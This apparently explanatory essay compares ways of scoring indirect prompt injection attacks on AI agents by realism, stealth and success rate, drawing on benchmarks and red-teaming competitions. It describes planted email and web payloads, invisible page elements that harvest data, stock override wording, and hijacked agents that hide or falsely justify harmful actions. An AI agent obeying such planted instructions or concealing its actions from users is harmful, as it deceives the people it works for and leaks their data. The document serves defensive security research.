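# Whether attacks on AI agents should be judged by how plausible they look to people

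## Three ways to score an attack on an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a user's behalf through tools, a web browser or a screen. People use agents to sort email, compare prices, fill in forms and fix software. These tasks require the agent to read material that strangers wrote, and a stranger can put something in that material that changes what the agent does next. Security researchers build such attacks to test how vulnerable agents are, and they score them in three ways. Some judge whether the planted material would look genuine to a person, some judge whether the user would ever find out about the attack, and some count how often the agent does what the attacker wanted.

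### How outside text becomes an instruction

An agent works in a loop. The software around the model gives it a text containing the user's request and a list of the tools it can call, such as one for searching the inbox or one for opening a page. The model writes a call to one of the tools, and the software runs it and adds the result to the same text. The model then processes the whole text again and writes its next call.

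Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that tool outputs typically go back into that text without any explicit mark of how far to trust them. The developer's instructions are supposed to take priority, followed by those of the business that runs the agent, then the user's, and finally material from the outside world. But the model receives all of it as one continuous text, and most agents have no firm barrier that prevents outside material from carrying the same authority as the developer's instructions.

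Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads, and it is called indirect because the attacker never types anything to the agent. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Not what you've signed up for* and traced the weakness to a blurred line between data and instructions. They listed several delivery routes, including emails, which anybody can send, and web page text that visitors cannot see. They got invisible page text to work against Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that could read whatever page the user had open. The risk is greater with agents because planted content can do more than slant an answer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) notes that it can trigger actions the user never intended or expose private information. The planted content is usually called the payload.

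Suppose a choir secretary asks her agent every morning to go through her inbox and tell her which messages need an answer. Today the inbox contains a newsletter from a garden shop and a reminder, titled "Hall booking", that the choir must confirm its rehearsal hall by Friday. Halfway down, the newsletter includes an instruction for email assistants to mark the "Hall booking" message as read and leave it out of the summary.

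The agent calls the mail tool, which returns both messages, so the line from the newsletter is now in the same text as the secretary's request. If the model treats the line as part of its job, its next call marks the hall reminder as read. The software carries out the call because an email agent has permission to mark messages as read. The agent then writes a summary that doesn't mention the hall, and the choir loses its booking.

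Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, used a similar scenario in a public competition, with a contract deadline in place of the choir's hall. Email injection also occurs outside research. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported that the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as the emails' recipients.

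### Counting successes

The usual score for such an attack is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

If the secretary's agent encounters the newsletter in twenty separate runs and marks the reminder as read in twelve of them, the rate is 12 ÷ 20, or 60 percent. Dziemian and colleagues compute it this way. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for agents, computes the same fraction over test cases instead of attempts. In either case, somebody has to decide what to count in the numerator and denominator.

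Deciding what counts as a successful attack is difficult. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) measured both how often agents started to follow the planted instruction and how often they finished the attacker's task. Agents started between 16 and 86 percent of the time but finished only between 0 and 17 percent. The researchers attributed the difference to agents not being capable enough to complete the task. Those were the agents of early 2025, and nobody should rely on limited capability as a defence now.

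The attempts counted in the denominator may include runs in which the agent never encountered the attack. *MobileProbe* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate phone apps. When a security expert chose in advance where to plant the payload, the agents never met it in 12 to 23 percent of the tasks, depending on the agent, because they took another route through the apps. A benchmark that counts those runs records an agent as safe when nothing attacked it.

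The chance that an attack succeeds also depends on the number of tries. If each try has a 1 percent chance of working and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Real tries are not independent, since an agent that ignores a payload once will tend to ignore it again, so the true figure is probably lower. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic published how results for its model Claude Opus 4.6 changed with persistence, from 1 attempt up to 200. The published rates ran from 0 to 78.6 percent depending on the surface, meaning the setting in which the agent met the attack, so a single quoted rate leaves out most of the variation.

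### Realism, stealth and effectiveness

The attack success rate measures machine effectiveness, which is how often the attack makes the agent do what the attacker wants, whatever people would think of it. Human-judged realism is how genuine and fitting the payload looks to people, and researchers usually measure it by asking for ratings. Stealth is how likely the attack is to go unnoticed by the overseer, the person who watches the agent, approves its actions or reads its results. The overseer might notice something in the payload, the agent's actions or its final answer.

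These three methods can give sharply conflicting results. The table gives invented figures for three versions of the choir case. Ten people rate each message from 1 (obviously fake) to 5 (entirely genuine), the agent runs twenty times, and the last column counts the successful attacks that the secretary failed to notice.

| Version | Realism | Effectiveness | Stealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden newsletter with a blunt order to email assistants | 1.4 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 12 |
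| Polite email, apparently from the hall, saying the booking is settled and the reminder can be marked as read | 4.6 | 3 of 20 | 3 of 3 |
| The blunt newsletter again, but the agent must list every message it marked as read | 1.4 | 12 of 20 | 1 of 12 |

The blunt newsletter works on this agent most of the time and the polite email hardly ever does, yet anyone ranking these attacks by realism would rate the email as the greater threat. The first and last rows use the same payload, but the secretary misses nearly every attack in the first and catches nearly every one in the last. A panel that sees only the newsletter can't predict this difference, because it depends on what the agent reports to her.

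Jin and colleagues, who report all three quantities separately, found a similar pattern in real measurements. Their attacks were equally effective against an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and against GUI-Owl, a small open model that can run on a phone, succeeding 85.1 percent of the time against each. To measure stealth, they took the tasks that each agent could complete when not attacked and calculated how often a successful attack still left the user's task done. This happened 68.1 percent of the time for Gemini and 46.4 percent for GUI-Owl. GUI-Owl, the weaker agent, more often failed at the user's task while carrying out the attacker's, which is something a user notices.

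That stealth figure only approximates whether a user would notice the attack. A user may find a strange message in the sent folder even though their shopping order went through, or may blame the app when an order fails. The figure also leaves out attacks meant to disrupt the task, because those succeed only if the task isn't completed.

To measure realism, the same team asked ten people to rate twenty payloads from 1 to 5. Text planted in ordinary messages and posts averaged 4.3 for how authentic it looked, and fake dialog boxes averaged 4.7. All twenty came from attacks that had already worked. The ratings therefore show that effective payloads can look authentic to people, but without ratings of failed payloads, we can't tell whether looking authentic made them effective.

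An attack can also score well on all three measures at once. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that would probably do fairly well on each, which outside researchers had used against ChatGPT. It reads like a dull follow-up about restructuring, with a deadline and a list of action items, one of which is for the assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside address. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user made one particular request.

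### Where a person might stand

Whether people would notice an attack depends on who is looking and what they can see. A person might be in one of three positions.

A person might see the payload before the agent does. The secretary could read the garden newsletter first, or a forum's regulars could scroll past a planted comment hours before any agent arrives. Human-judged realism seems most clearly relevant here, because people may delete or report a payload that looks wrong. But it isn't the only thing that matters, since a payload can also get past these readers by being invisible, like the page text that Greshake and colleagues used.

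A person might watch the agent work, or approve its actions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes confirmations before consequential steps, such as sending an email or completing a purchase, and a Watch Mode for supervising ChatGPT's agent. OpenAI also describes a check for cases where the agent is about to pass information from a conversation to a third party, in which the system either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for approval. The overseer sees the action, but perhaps not the email that caused it. A well-written payload therefore doesn't help the attacker if the screen shows that the agent wants to send an employee's home address to a stranger, and clumsy writing may not hurt the attacker's chances if the action looks routine. Few designers would ask a user to confirm a minor action, such as marking a message as read.

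A person might read the result afterwards. Dziemian and colleagues argue that most users are in this position, since they tend to see only the agent's final response. Logs of the agent's actions usually exist, but they are too long and complicated for people to check in practice. The choir secretary gets a summary that leaves out the hall. She could catch the omission if she remembered the deadline, but she uses the agent so that she doesn't have to remember deadlines.

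There may be nobody in any of these places, as when an agent works through an inbox overnight and its owner only glances at the outcome. OpenAI advises against broad instructions, such as telling an agent to review emails and take whatever action is needed, because they make it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. Broad instructions also make a wrong action harder to spot, because the overseer has no clear idea of what the agent should have done.

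### Looking real and being possible

Researchers call an attack "realistic" in two senses that are easy to confuse. The first is realism of appearance, which a panel of raters judges. The second is realism of the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and of who might notice. A threat model is realistic if actual attackers could meet its terms. Chu describes the attacker by position (an outsider, a legitimate user or a supplier of the agent's parts), knowledge of the system, goal, and persistence over time.

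An attack can look absurd and still be possible for anyone with an ordinary account. Evtimov and colleagues planted attack text on working copies of GitLab, a site where programmers collaborate, and of the forum Reddit. Their attacker could only open an issue, write a post or leave a comment, as anyone with a free account can. The attacker could not change the page layout, create pop-ups or edit other people's comments. The text opened with "ATTENTION: NEW IMPORTANT AND URGENT" and said that the reader must visit a certain address before doing anything else. Few people would take it for a normal comment, but it still diverted agents.

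The same researchers criticize earlier work for giving the attacker too much control. They point out that someone who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers from every visitor without hijacking an agent. Even if the form looked flawless, a shopkeeper would learn little from this attack about the danger from an ordinary customer who leaves a hostile review.

An attack can also have a payload that looks flawless to people but require knowledge the attacker can't get. Evtimov and colleagues discuss an earlier attack in which a seller posts a product photo with changes too small to see, which make the agent prefer that product. A person looking at the listing would see nothing wrong, and any seller can upload a photo. But the attack assumed full knowledge of how the agent works, which the companies behind most web agents keep private.

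An attack that looks more authentic can also require more access. Jin and colleagues left out windows that float above other apps because Android does not grant apps that permission by default. They kept fake dialog boxes, which appear only if the user has installed an unofficial copy of an app, such as a version with the advertisements removed. The planted messages needed only the ability to send a message or publish a post. The dialog boxes got a slightly higher rating for authenticity, so a defender who ranked the two attacks by appearance would put the harder one first.

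The choir newsletter attack does fairly well on access. Anyone can email the secretary, but the attacker has to know that a message titled "Hall booking" exists to name it as the one to bury. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own scenarios, where attackers could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to target. Real attackers would have to find these things out first, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack.

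The practice of judging attacks by whether people would notice them is older than AI agents. It came from research on adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong), mainly images. Researchers usually required the change to an image to be so small that a person would still see the same picture.

An attack on an email agent may have no original picture to stay close to, and perhaps no person will see it. A company choosing between two models might reasonably care only about how often each one follows a stranger's instructions. But that rate doesn't measure whether the company's approval screen protects anybody.

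## The case for scoring how realistic an attack looks to people

An attack that fools an agent in a laboratory can work in the outside world only if people don't remove it before an agent reads it. If the choir secretary sees the garden newsletter first and deletes it, her agent never reads the line about the hall booking. Jin and colleagues give this kind of reason for asking people to rate the payloads in MobileProbe, their test of phone agents. A program can record whether an attack succeeds, they say, but only a person can judge whether the payload would get past people. Two other arguments for realism concern the software. Agents may reject content that doesn't fit its surroundings, and a test full of absurd payloads may reward defences that catch nothing else.

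### When the attack has to get past a person

In some attacks, a person has to accept the content before the agent reads it. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) describes one on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The attacker posts what looks like an ordinary bug report. A developer asks an agent to deal with it, and the agent copies information from the developer's private projects into a public one. If the report had looked like gibberish, the developer would presumably have closed it.

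In *PromptFix*, Rebholz describes a February 2026 exercise in which Anthropic staff attacked their own company to test its defences. They emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it. The employee pasted it into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the attackers stole the employee's credentials for Amazon's cloud service. MobileProbe's fake dialog boxes also depend on a person, but it is the unofficial app the user installs that has to look genuine, and nobody rated how genuine it looked.

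Software also removes suspicious content. Microsoft (2026) announced that its email protection would automatically quarantine messages it identifies with high confidence as prompt injection, so the blunt newsletter might never arrive. But a filter may not flag the same messages a person would find suspicious. Anthropic's example of prompt injection is a vendor's email with white text, invisible to the recipient, that tells the agent to forward confidential messages. A panel shown this email as it appears on screen would rate it as realistic without seeing the payload. If the researchers revealed the white text, the panel would lower its rating because of a flaw that no recipient would notice.

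The argument from removal therefore covers only payloads that somebody will see and can remove. A payload shown on screen can still go unnoticed. Chang and colleagues label an attack "visible" if the screen shows it, whether or not anyone pays attention.

### The comparison with social engineering

Social engineering means getting access or information by deceiving people, as phishing emails do. OpenAI defines prompt injection as a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. In March 2026, it wrote that the most effective real attacks increasingly look more like social engineering than simple commands to override instructions. An attacker could once add orders for visiting agents to a Wikipedia article, and models would often obey. As models became less vulnerable to this, attackers began supplying pretexts. OpenAI gives no counts to support the trend, though it is well placed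 to see attacks on its own products.

OpenAI says that filters which classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary usually miss fully developed attacks that read like plausible office mail. It says that spotting such an attack amounts to spotting a lie, often without the context needed to check it. If OpenAI is right, testers should worry most about these payloads. Anthropic trains its models to refuse injections even when they are designed to look authoritative or urgent.

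OpenAI and Anthropic had already compared prompt injection to the deception of people. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's December statement that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, quotes Anthropic likening prompt injection to phishing that August. Anthropic's example was hidden text telling the agent to disregard its previous instructions, which would not convince a person who could read it.

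The Decoder, a technology news site, called OpenAI's comparison misleading. The problem for scoring attacks is that a phishing email has to convince a person, while an injection has to work on a model. The comparison therefore supports human ratings only to the extent that the same things work on both.

OpenAI itself draws a different lesson, likening an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie successfully, so it limits how much the worker can give away, which works equally well however skillful the lie is.

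### What a test full of absurd payloads misses

The argument about tests has better evidence. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) grouped detection results from three benchmarks by type of attack. Detectors that look for telltale patterns caught about 92 percent of injections that openly tried to override the model's instructions, but only about 37 percent of subtler ones that read like legitimate requests. On a test with 90 open injections and 10 subtle ones, such a detector would catch about 86.5 percent (0.92 × 90 + 0.37 × 10). With 10 open injections and 90 subtle ones, it would catch about 42.5 percent.

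Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) removed the telltale phrases in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They wrote 4,200 pairs of ordinary business emails that differed in a single clause. In one pair, for instance, the first version falsely claimed that company policy had already authorized the assistant to reply, and the second merely said that an automated reply would be fine. Two detectors made by Meta performed close to chance, with AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless item, so guessing would score 0.5. A careful person given only the email might do no better, since nothing in it shows whether the authorization is real.

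Two models also received the emails when their user had asked only for a summary, so they should not have replied to any. Meta's Llama 3.3 replied to 49.8 percent of the neutral emails and 54 percent of those claiming authority. SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, at 85.1 and 88.2 percent. The false claim of authority added only three or four points for each model, and a routine-looking request was usually enough without it.

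Detectors can also make the opposite mistake and flag harmless text. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied detectors that read a model's internal activity. They found that text length and position in the conversation were enough to score 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation, without using the model. Standard detectors flagged 92 to 98 percent of harmless text formatted like an injection. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut this to between 3 and 16 percent. A good test therefore needs realistic harmless content as well as realistic attacks.

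Agents now do very well on some existing tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and that only 2 percent succeeded after fifteen attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, asked whether this resistance extends to attacks that stay close to the user's task. If the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50, an unrelated attack might try to change the account password, while a nearby one might ask for a payment of 51.

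On tasks such as answering questions from a document, with three tries each, the unrelated attacks worked on Claude Opus 5 in 2.4 percent of cases, while attacks aimed at a nearby wrong answer worked in 19.2 percent. For SecAlign, the rate rose from 3.2 to 36.7 percent. All seven models tested did worse against the attacks aimed at a nearby answer.

This is weaker support for realism than it looks, because only the result the attacker wanted resembled legitimate work. The payloads were one-line orders, such as an instruction to say that the adrenal gland produces only adrenaline, and the researchers dropped each one at a random point in a document, which many readers would find odd. A panel asked whether the planted sentence looked genuine would be rating the sentence, not the result. Gong and colleagues also warn that they changed the attacker's goal, so they haven't shown that staying close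 to the task helps an attacker whose goal is fixed, such as someone who wants an employee's home address and gains nothing from a payment that is off by one.

Chang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with the same limitation. They took 40 cases from AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks with planted attacks, none of which worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. They had a model rewrite the cases so that the planted instruction concerned the user's own task, applied only under a stated condition, and changed the content of an action without adding a new one. Seven of the 40 rewritten cases worked. Because all three properties changed at once, the experiment can't show how much staying on topic contributed. It does show that a perfect score on the original cases was weaker evidence of security than it seemed.

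### What MobileProbe measured

In MobileProbe, Jin and colleagues collected data on realism, stealth and effectiveness for attacks from the same set. The set has 83 attack instances in 12 phone apps, 44 using planted text and 39 using fake dialog boxes. The attacker tries to get information in 27 instances, cause an unauthorized change or message in 28, and spoil the user's task in the other 28. The team tested Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, Gemini paired with a small model that finds where to tap on the screen, and GUI-Owl.

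| | Gemini | Gemini with helper | GUI-Owl |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's task completed, no attack | 54.6% | 56.6% | 26.5% |
| MobileProbe attack succeeded | 85.1% | 86.3% | 85.1% |
| User's task still completed after a successful attack | 68.1% | 65.4% | 46.4% |
| Attack succeeded, template from an earlier benchmark | 6.8% | 8.0% | 34.5% |
| Attack succeeded, payload a model wrote for that screen in one go | 8.0% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

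The headline success rates describe a persistent attacker. The team allowed up to fifteen live runs per task to find a payload that worked, so a single message would succeed less often. Fake dialogs also had an easier test of success than planted text. A dialog succeeded if the agent tapped "Accept", whereas planted text generally had to produce a result that a program could find on the phone, with a model's reading of the agent's actions as a supplement. Dialogs succeeded 88.9 to 95.7 percent of the time, and text 78 to 81.8 percent. Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to dialogs looking more like legitimate system prompts, but the easier test may explain some of it.

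The third row of the table, the researchers' measure of stealth, is based on few tasks. It excludes attacks meant to spoil the user's task, which leaves 55 instances, and counts only those whose task the agent completes when it isn't attacked. If GUI-Owl's 26.5 percent completion rate holds among the 55, its 46.4 percent on this measure is based on about 15 tasks, compared with about 30 for Gemini. The researchers also chose these attack goals so that they wouldn't interfere with the user's task, which makes completion more likely.

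The last two rows of the table weaken the claim that agents reject whatever doesn't fit. Jin and colleagues attribute the templates' poor results to a mismatch with the apps. But payloads written for the specific screen did hardly better than the templates on the two Gemini agents, and less than half as well on GUI-Owl. Revising payloads in response to the agent's actions mattered far more. Without that step, the success rate on Gemini fell from 85.1 to 28.5 percent.

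Another of their comparisons gives better evidence for realism. Before each live run, two models scored whether a payload suited the page and looked natural on it, and the system discarded the worst. Without this check, success on Gemini fell to 63.9 percent, and the average number of live runs rose from 7.9 to 12.8. Plausibility, or something close to it, evidently helped. But the judges were models instructed to assess whether an *agent* would take the content for legitimate, so a payload could pass the check and still look odd to a person.

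### What the ratings can establish

Ten daily smartphone users rated MobileProbe's payloads without knowing that the screenshots contained attacks. They saw ten examples of planted text and ten fake dialogs. They scored how authentic the planted content looked, how well it fitted the page and the task, and how reasonable the requested action seemed.

| Average rating | Planted text | Fake dialog |
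|---|---|---|
| Authenticity of appearance | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Coherence with the page and task | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Plausibility of the requested action | 3.2 | 3.4 |

The authenticity score of 4.3 for planted text is less informative than it seems, because it mostly measures how well MobileProbe imitated the app. The scale rates styling, layout and rendering, and in the test MobileProbe drew the text on top of the app and copied its fonts and colours. In a real attack, the app itself would display the attacker's message in its own font, as it does with everyone's messages.

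The plausibility scores are more informative. On that scale, a 3 means the action is possible in some situations but departs from the main task, and a 4 means a security-aware user may question it. On average, the raters had reservations about these actions, but Gemini had carried out all of them, so an attack evidently doesn't need to ask for something people find natural.

The ratings can't show whether natural-looking attacks work more often, since all twenty payloads had worked. The automatic check also discarded implausible payloads before they could be tried on any agent, so the successful attacks would look plausible even if plausibility had no effect on success.

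Jin and colleagues don't mention including genuine screens for comparison either. One of their payloads, a promotional message in a product description, led the agent to order two sets of temporary tattoos when the user wanted one. Real shops routinely urge customers to buy more, so a panel might well give a genuine promotion 3.2 for plausibility. Without ratings of genuine screens, we can't tell whether 3.2 is a low score. Similarly, Kale and Vishwanath's detectors looked good until someone tested them on harmless text of the same form.

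The ratings may also overstate what people would catch in practice. The raters were given a specific piece of content to judge, so they presumably read it with some care, while a shopper scrolling past the same paragraph may not read it at all. But the ratings could understate what people catch when the recipient knows something the raters don't. Another payload claimed that the sender of an email had a new phone number and asked for a meeting to be confirmed by text message. A stranger looking at a screenshot can't know whether the number is right, but the recipient may have called the sender on the old one that morning.

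### Ratings as a cheap screen

Defenders of human ratings can reply that the ratings don't need to predict whether an attack will succeed to be useful. Ten people scoring 20 screenshots on three scales produce 600 scores in perhaps an afternoon, while a live test means running an agent through phone tasks that average about 28 steps. If a panel can filter out payloads that no attacker would ever deploy, researchers can use their live runs to test the rest. The savings from MobileProbe's automatic check suggest that such filtering has some value.

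It is hard to know which attacks no attacker would deploy. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so an attacker who learns that the garden newsletter works 12 times out of 20 has good reason to send it, however a panel rates its style. The shouted "urgent" comments that Evtimov and colleagues planted on GitLab and Reddit diverted agents, though they would probably fail the screen too. Screening by appearance makes the most sense when a person has to act on the content before the agent does, as with the GitHub bug report or the prompt that Anthropic's employee pasted. If all ten raters say they would have closed the report, few developers are likely to hand it to an agent.

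## The case for scoring whether the user finds out

Once an agent has acted on a planted instruction, how convincing the payload looked hardly matters. The user can still limit the damage if she learns what happened in time. The choir secretary, for example, can confirm the hall before Friday if her agent reports that it marked the reminder as read.

Dziemian and colleagues therefore argue for measuring concealment. A hijacked agent may even invent a plausible explanation for its actions, and a user who believes that explanation will probably accept the result as legitimate. Dziemian calls going undetected "the condition that enables real damage at scale" in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026). His employer, Gray Swan, sells monitoring for AI agents and so benefits if companies believe this, but readers can check the argument without relying on his word.

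We can divide the loss from a successful attack into a part that the user could still undo, R, and a permanent part, P, that remains however quickly she notices. If d is the chance that she notices in time, then

expected loss = P + (1 − d) × R

In the choir's case, P is close to zero. If losing the hall would cost $500, the expected loss is $50 when the secretary has a 90 percent chance of noticing and $450 when she has a 10 percent chance. The attack success rate is the same in both cases.

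### Hidden payloads and hidden outcomes

A payload that people can't see is different from an outcome they can't detect. Anyone who opens the garden newsletter can read the instruction it contains for email assistants, yet the secretary may never learn that her agent obeyed it. Conversely, invisible text on a hotel's website might make an agent book a suite instead of a single room, and the user would see the price in the confirmation.

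In *EIA* (short for "environmental injection attack"), Liao, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that adds an invisible element to a web page to collect personal information the agent types into it. In the paper's example, a user wants to buy a gift card for a friend. The agent enters the friend's name in the invisible field, the page sends it to the attacker, and the agent continues with the purchase. A user watching the screen would see an ordinary page and, after the purchase, would find the right gift card. The researchers required the attack to leave the user's task intact because a user who noticed a problem might blacklist the site. MobileProbe's stealth measure, which counts completed tasks, is based on similar reasoning.

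The team tested 177 steps from tasks on realistic websites, using models that are now several generations old. The attack captured a specific personal detail in up to 70 percent of steps, but it never captured the user's whole request while the element stayed invisible. The agent planned its next action from a picture of the page and then consulted the page's code, so an invisible element could affect where it typed but not what it planned to do. When the researchers made the element faintly visible, the attack captured the whole request in 16 percent of steps.

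Hiding a payload can therefore make it less effective. *AgentCanary* (2026), which tests agents in working software environments, describes a similar trade-off for text. Surrounding a malicious instruction with harmless material makes it harder to spot but often weakens it.

Liao and colleagues found that careful inspection could reveal the invisible element when it didn't fit the page well, because it still took up space. An attacker willing to do more work could make the altered page look identical to the original. But this attacker has to be the site's developer or have tampered with software the developer uses, so Evtimov and colleagues' objection to attackers who already control the page applies here too.

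### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Dziemian and colleagues required attacks to be concealed from the user to count as successful in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. They published the results in March 2026. Participants tried to hijack 13 models from nine developers in 41 scenarios. Agents called tools such as email and shopping services in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15 and operated a graphical interface in 8.

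Each scenario began with a conversation already under way and a marked place for the payload. A participant wrote the payload, chose a model whose name the organisers had disguised, and read its response. The participant could then revise the payload or submit the attempt for judging. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, not counting duplicates, and submitted 67,634 of them. Of the submitted attempts, 8,648 succeeded, which is about 3.2 percent of all attempts made. The fifty most active participants accounted for roughly 88 percent of the activity. The reported results cover 37 scenarios because the organisers left out four they had used in a pilot round.

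Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one successful attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios and on Opus in 13. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called tools (4.82 percent), followed by agents operating a graphical interface (3.13 percent) and coding agents (2.51 percent). The researchers suggest that the coding scenarios may have been harder to attack because they used real transcripts, which perhaps resembled the models' safety training.

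The team also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Only 2.5 percent worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53 percent on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The 44 attacks that had originally worked on Opus succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the competition, fell for 16 percent of the attacks, compared with 45 percent for its predecessor. Some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model, so a single run doesn't reliably show whether an attack works.

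### What the judges counted as concealed

The competition used two judges. The first was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by comparing its tool calls with the one the attacker wanted. The second was a language model that scored the agent's response from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, with a threshold of 7 on each. Its input was the conversation without the payload.

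One coffee purchase shows why the action check is necessary. The attacker wanted the agent to order a three-pack instead of the single pack the user had requested. The agent ordered the single pack, and its answer passed the concealment check because it contained nothing suspicious. Only the action check showed that the attack had failed.

In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to satisfy both judges. Seven used only the action check, so an attack could succeed there even if the agent told the user everything. The other two used only the model's score. Dziemian says an attack counted only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it, but that is wrong for these nine scenarios.

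The scoring instructions raise a more serious problem. According to the researchers, the concealment criterion covers both the planted instruction and the harmful action. But in their published example, the score depends mainly on whether the agent shows any sign of suspicion. A coding agent finds a malicious command in a project file, and the highest scores go to an agent that runs the command and presents this as a helpful step. A developer who reads that answer learns that the agent ran something, and may recognise that it was dangerous.

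Another published criterion requires the agent to justify a destructive command as routine maintenance. An agent that runs the command without justifying it gets 2 or 3 out of 10, so the attack fails. This could exclude attacks that are better hidden, because an answer that never mentions the command gives the user less to question than one that explains it.

The threshold is uncertain too. The researchers chose 7 based on earlier competitions and did not tune it on this one. They write that scores must exceed 7, but their sample scoring guides label a 7 as a success, so the result for an answer that scores exactly 7 depends on which rule the software followed.

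*What Did You Do Behind My Back?!*, a 2026 study, takes a clearer approach by splitting the attack success rate into covert successes, which leave no trace in the agent's final reply, and overt ones, which the user can detect.

That split still relies on a model to read the replies. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), which uses the same measure, reports good agreement between its model judge and human reviewers, though the reviewers did not check every defence tested. This agreement suggests that the model can detect whether a reply mentions the action, but it doesn't show how many busy users would read that far or understand the reply.

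The user may also find out later. *Will the User Ever Know?* tested single exchanges and acknowledges that users might spot an attack as a conversation continues. Users can also discover some attacks without any further conversation. If the coffee attack had worked, the user would have learned of it when three packs arrived, whatever the agent had said.

### How much the requirement hides

A success rate that counts only concealed attacks leaves out harmful actions that the agent revealed. Anyone comparing the Arena's figures with an ordinary attack success rate needs to know how many were left out, and Dziemian and colleagues give enough information for a rough estimate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts, and about 53 percent of those attempts also passed the check on the answer, which together give the published success rate of 8.5 percent. For the Claude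 models, the first column of the table is the published success rate divided by the share that passed the answer check.

| Model | Took the harmful action | Share of those that also passed the answer check | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 16% | about 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3.1% | 41.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 2.7% | 37.1% | 1.0% |
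| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2.1% | 23.7% | 0.5% |

By this estimate, Opus 4.5 took the harmful action at about four times its published rate. Gemini's published rate is 17 times that of Opus, but it took the harmful action only about eight times as often. These figures are approximate because the published rates are rounded and some scenarios used only one judge.

They may also be too low, because participants read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it. Someone who saw the agent take the harmful action and then warn the user had little reason to submit the attempt, so the judges may never have seen many attempts like this.

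Users would not necessarily have caught every harmful action that failed the answer check. Some answers may have failed because they lacked a false justification, and others because they contained a hint of doubt that a user could easily miss. We therefore know roughly how many harmful actions the requirement removed from the score, but not how many of them users would have discovered.

Even so, the two rates are useful separately. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was harder to attack overall than its older Nova 1 Premier, but its harmful actions passed the answer check more often, 37.8 percent of the time compared with 33.2 percent. That difference matters to a company that relies on employees to read an agent's answers.

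### When noticing comes too late

Gray Swan has kept running the competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the AI company Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It describes the scenarios as attempts to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying data, compromising a system or making an unintended payment.

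Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark built from the 2026 rounds. Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks, covering 37 scenarios, that had worked across several models. Attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded in 1 percent of cases against Fable 5.1, 4.8 percent against Claude Opus 5 and 6.5 percent against Claude Fable 5. The rate was 9.2 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent for most of the others. The Decoder's figure of 2 percent for Opus 5 apparently came from a smaller version of this benchmark. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in its own *System Card* (2026).

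These percentages aren't comparable with the 0.5 to 8.5 percent from the original competition, because attackers could try repeatedly, using attacks that Gray Swan had selected for working widely. Anthropic's discussion of the benchmark doesn't mention concealment, and neither does *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an account of the original contest by CAISI, the US government centre that helped analyse it.

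There is a good reason to count irreversible harm whether or not the agent conceals it. If an agent sends an employee's home address to a stranger and tells the user a second later, the stranger still has the address. In the formula, R is then close to zero, so the chance of noticing makes almost no difference. Willison (2026) advises against deploying any system in which prompt injection could cause irreversible damage. In the case he was discussing, 6,000 attacks had failed, but he pointed out that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through.

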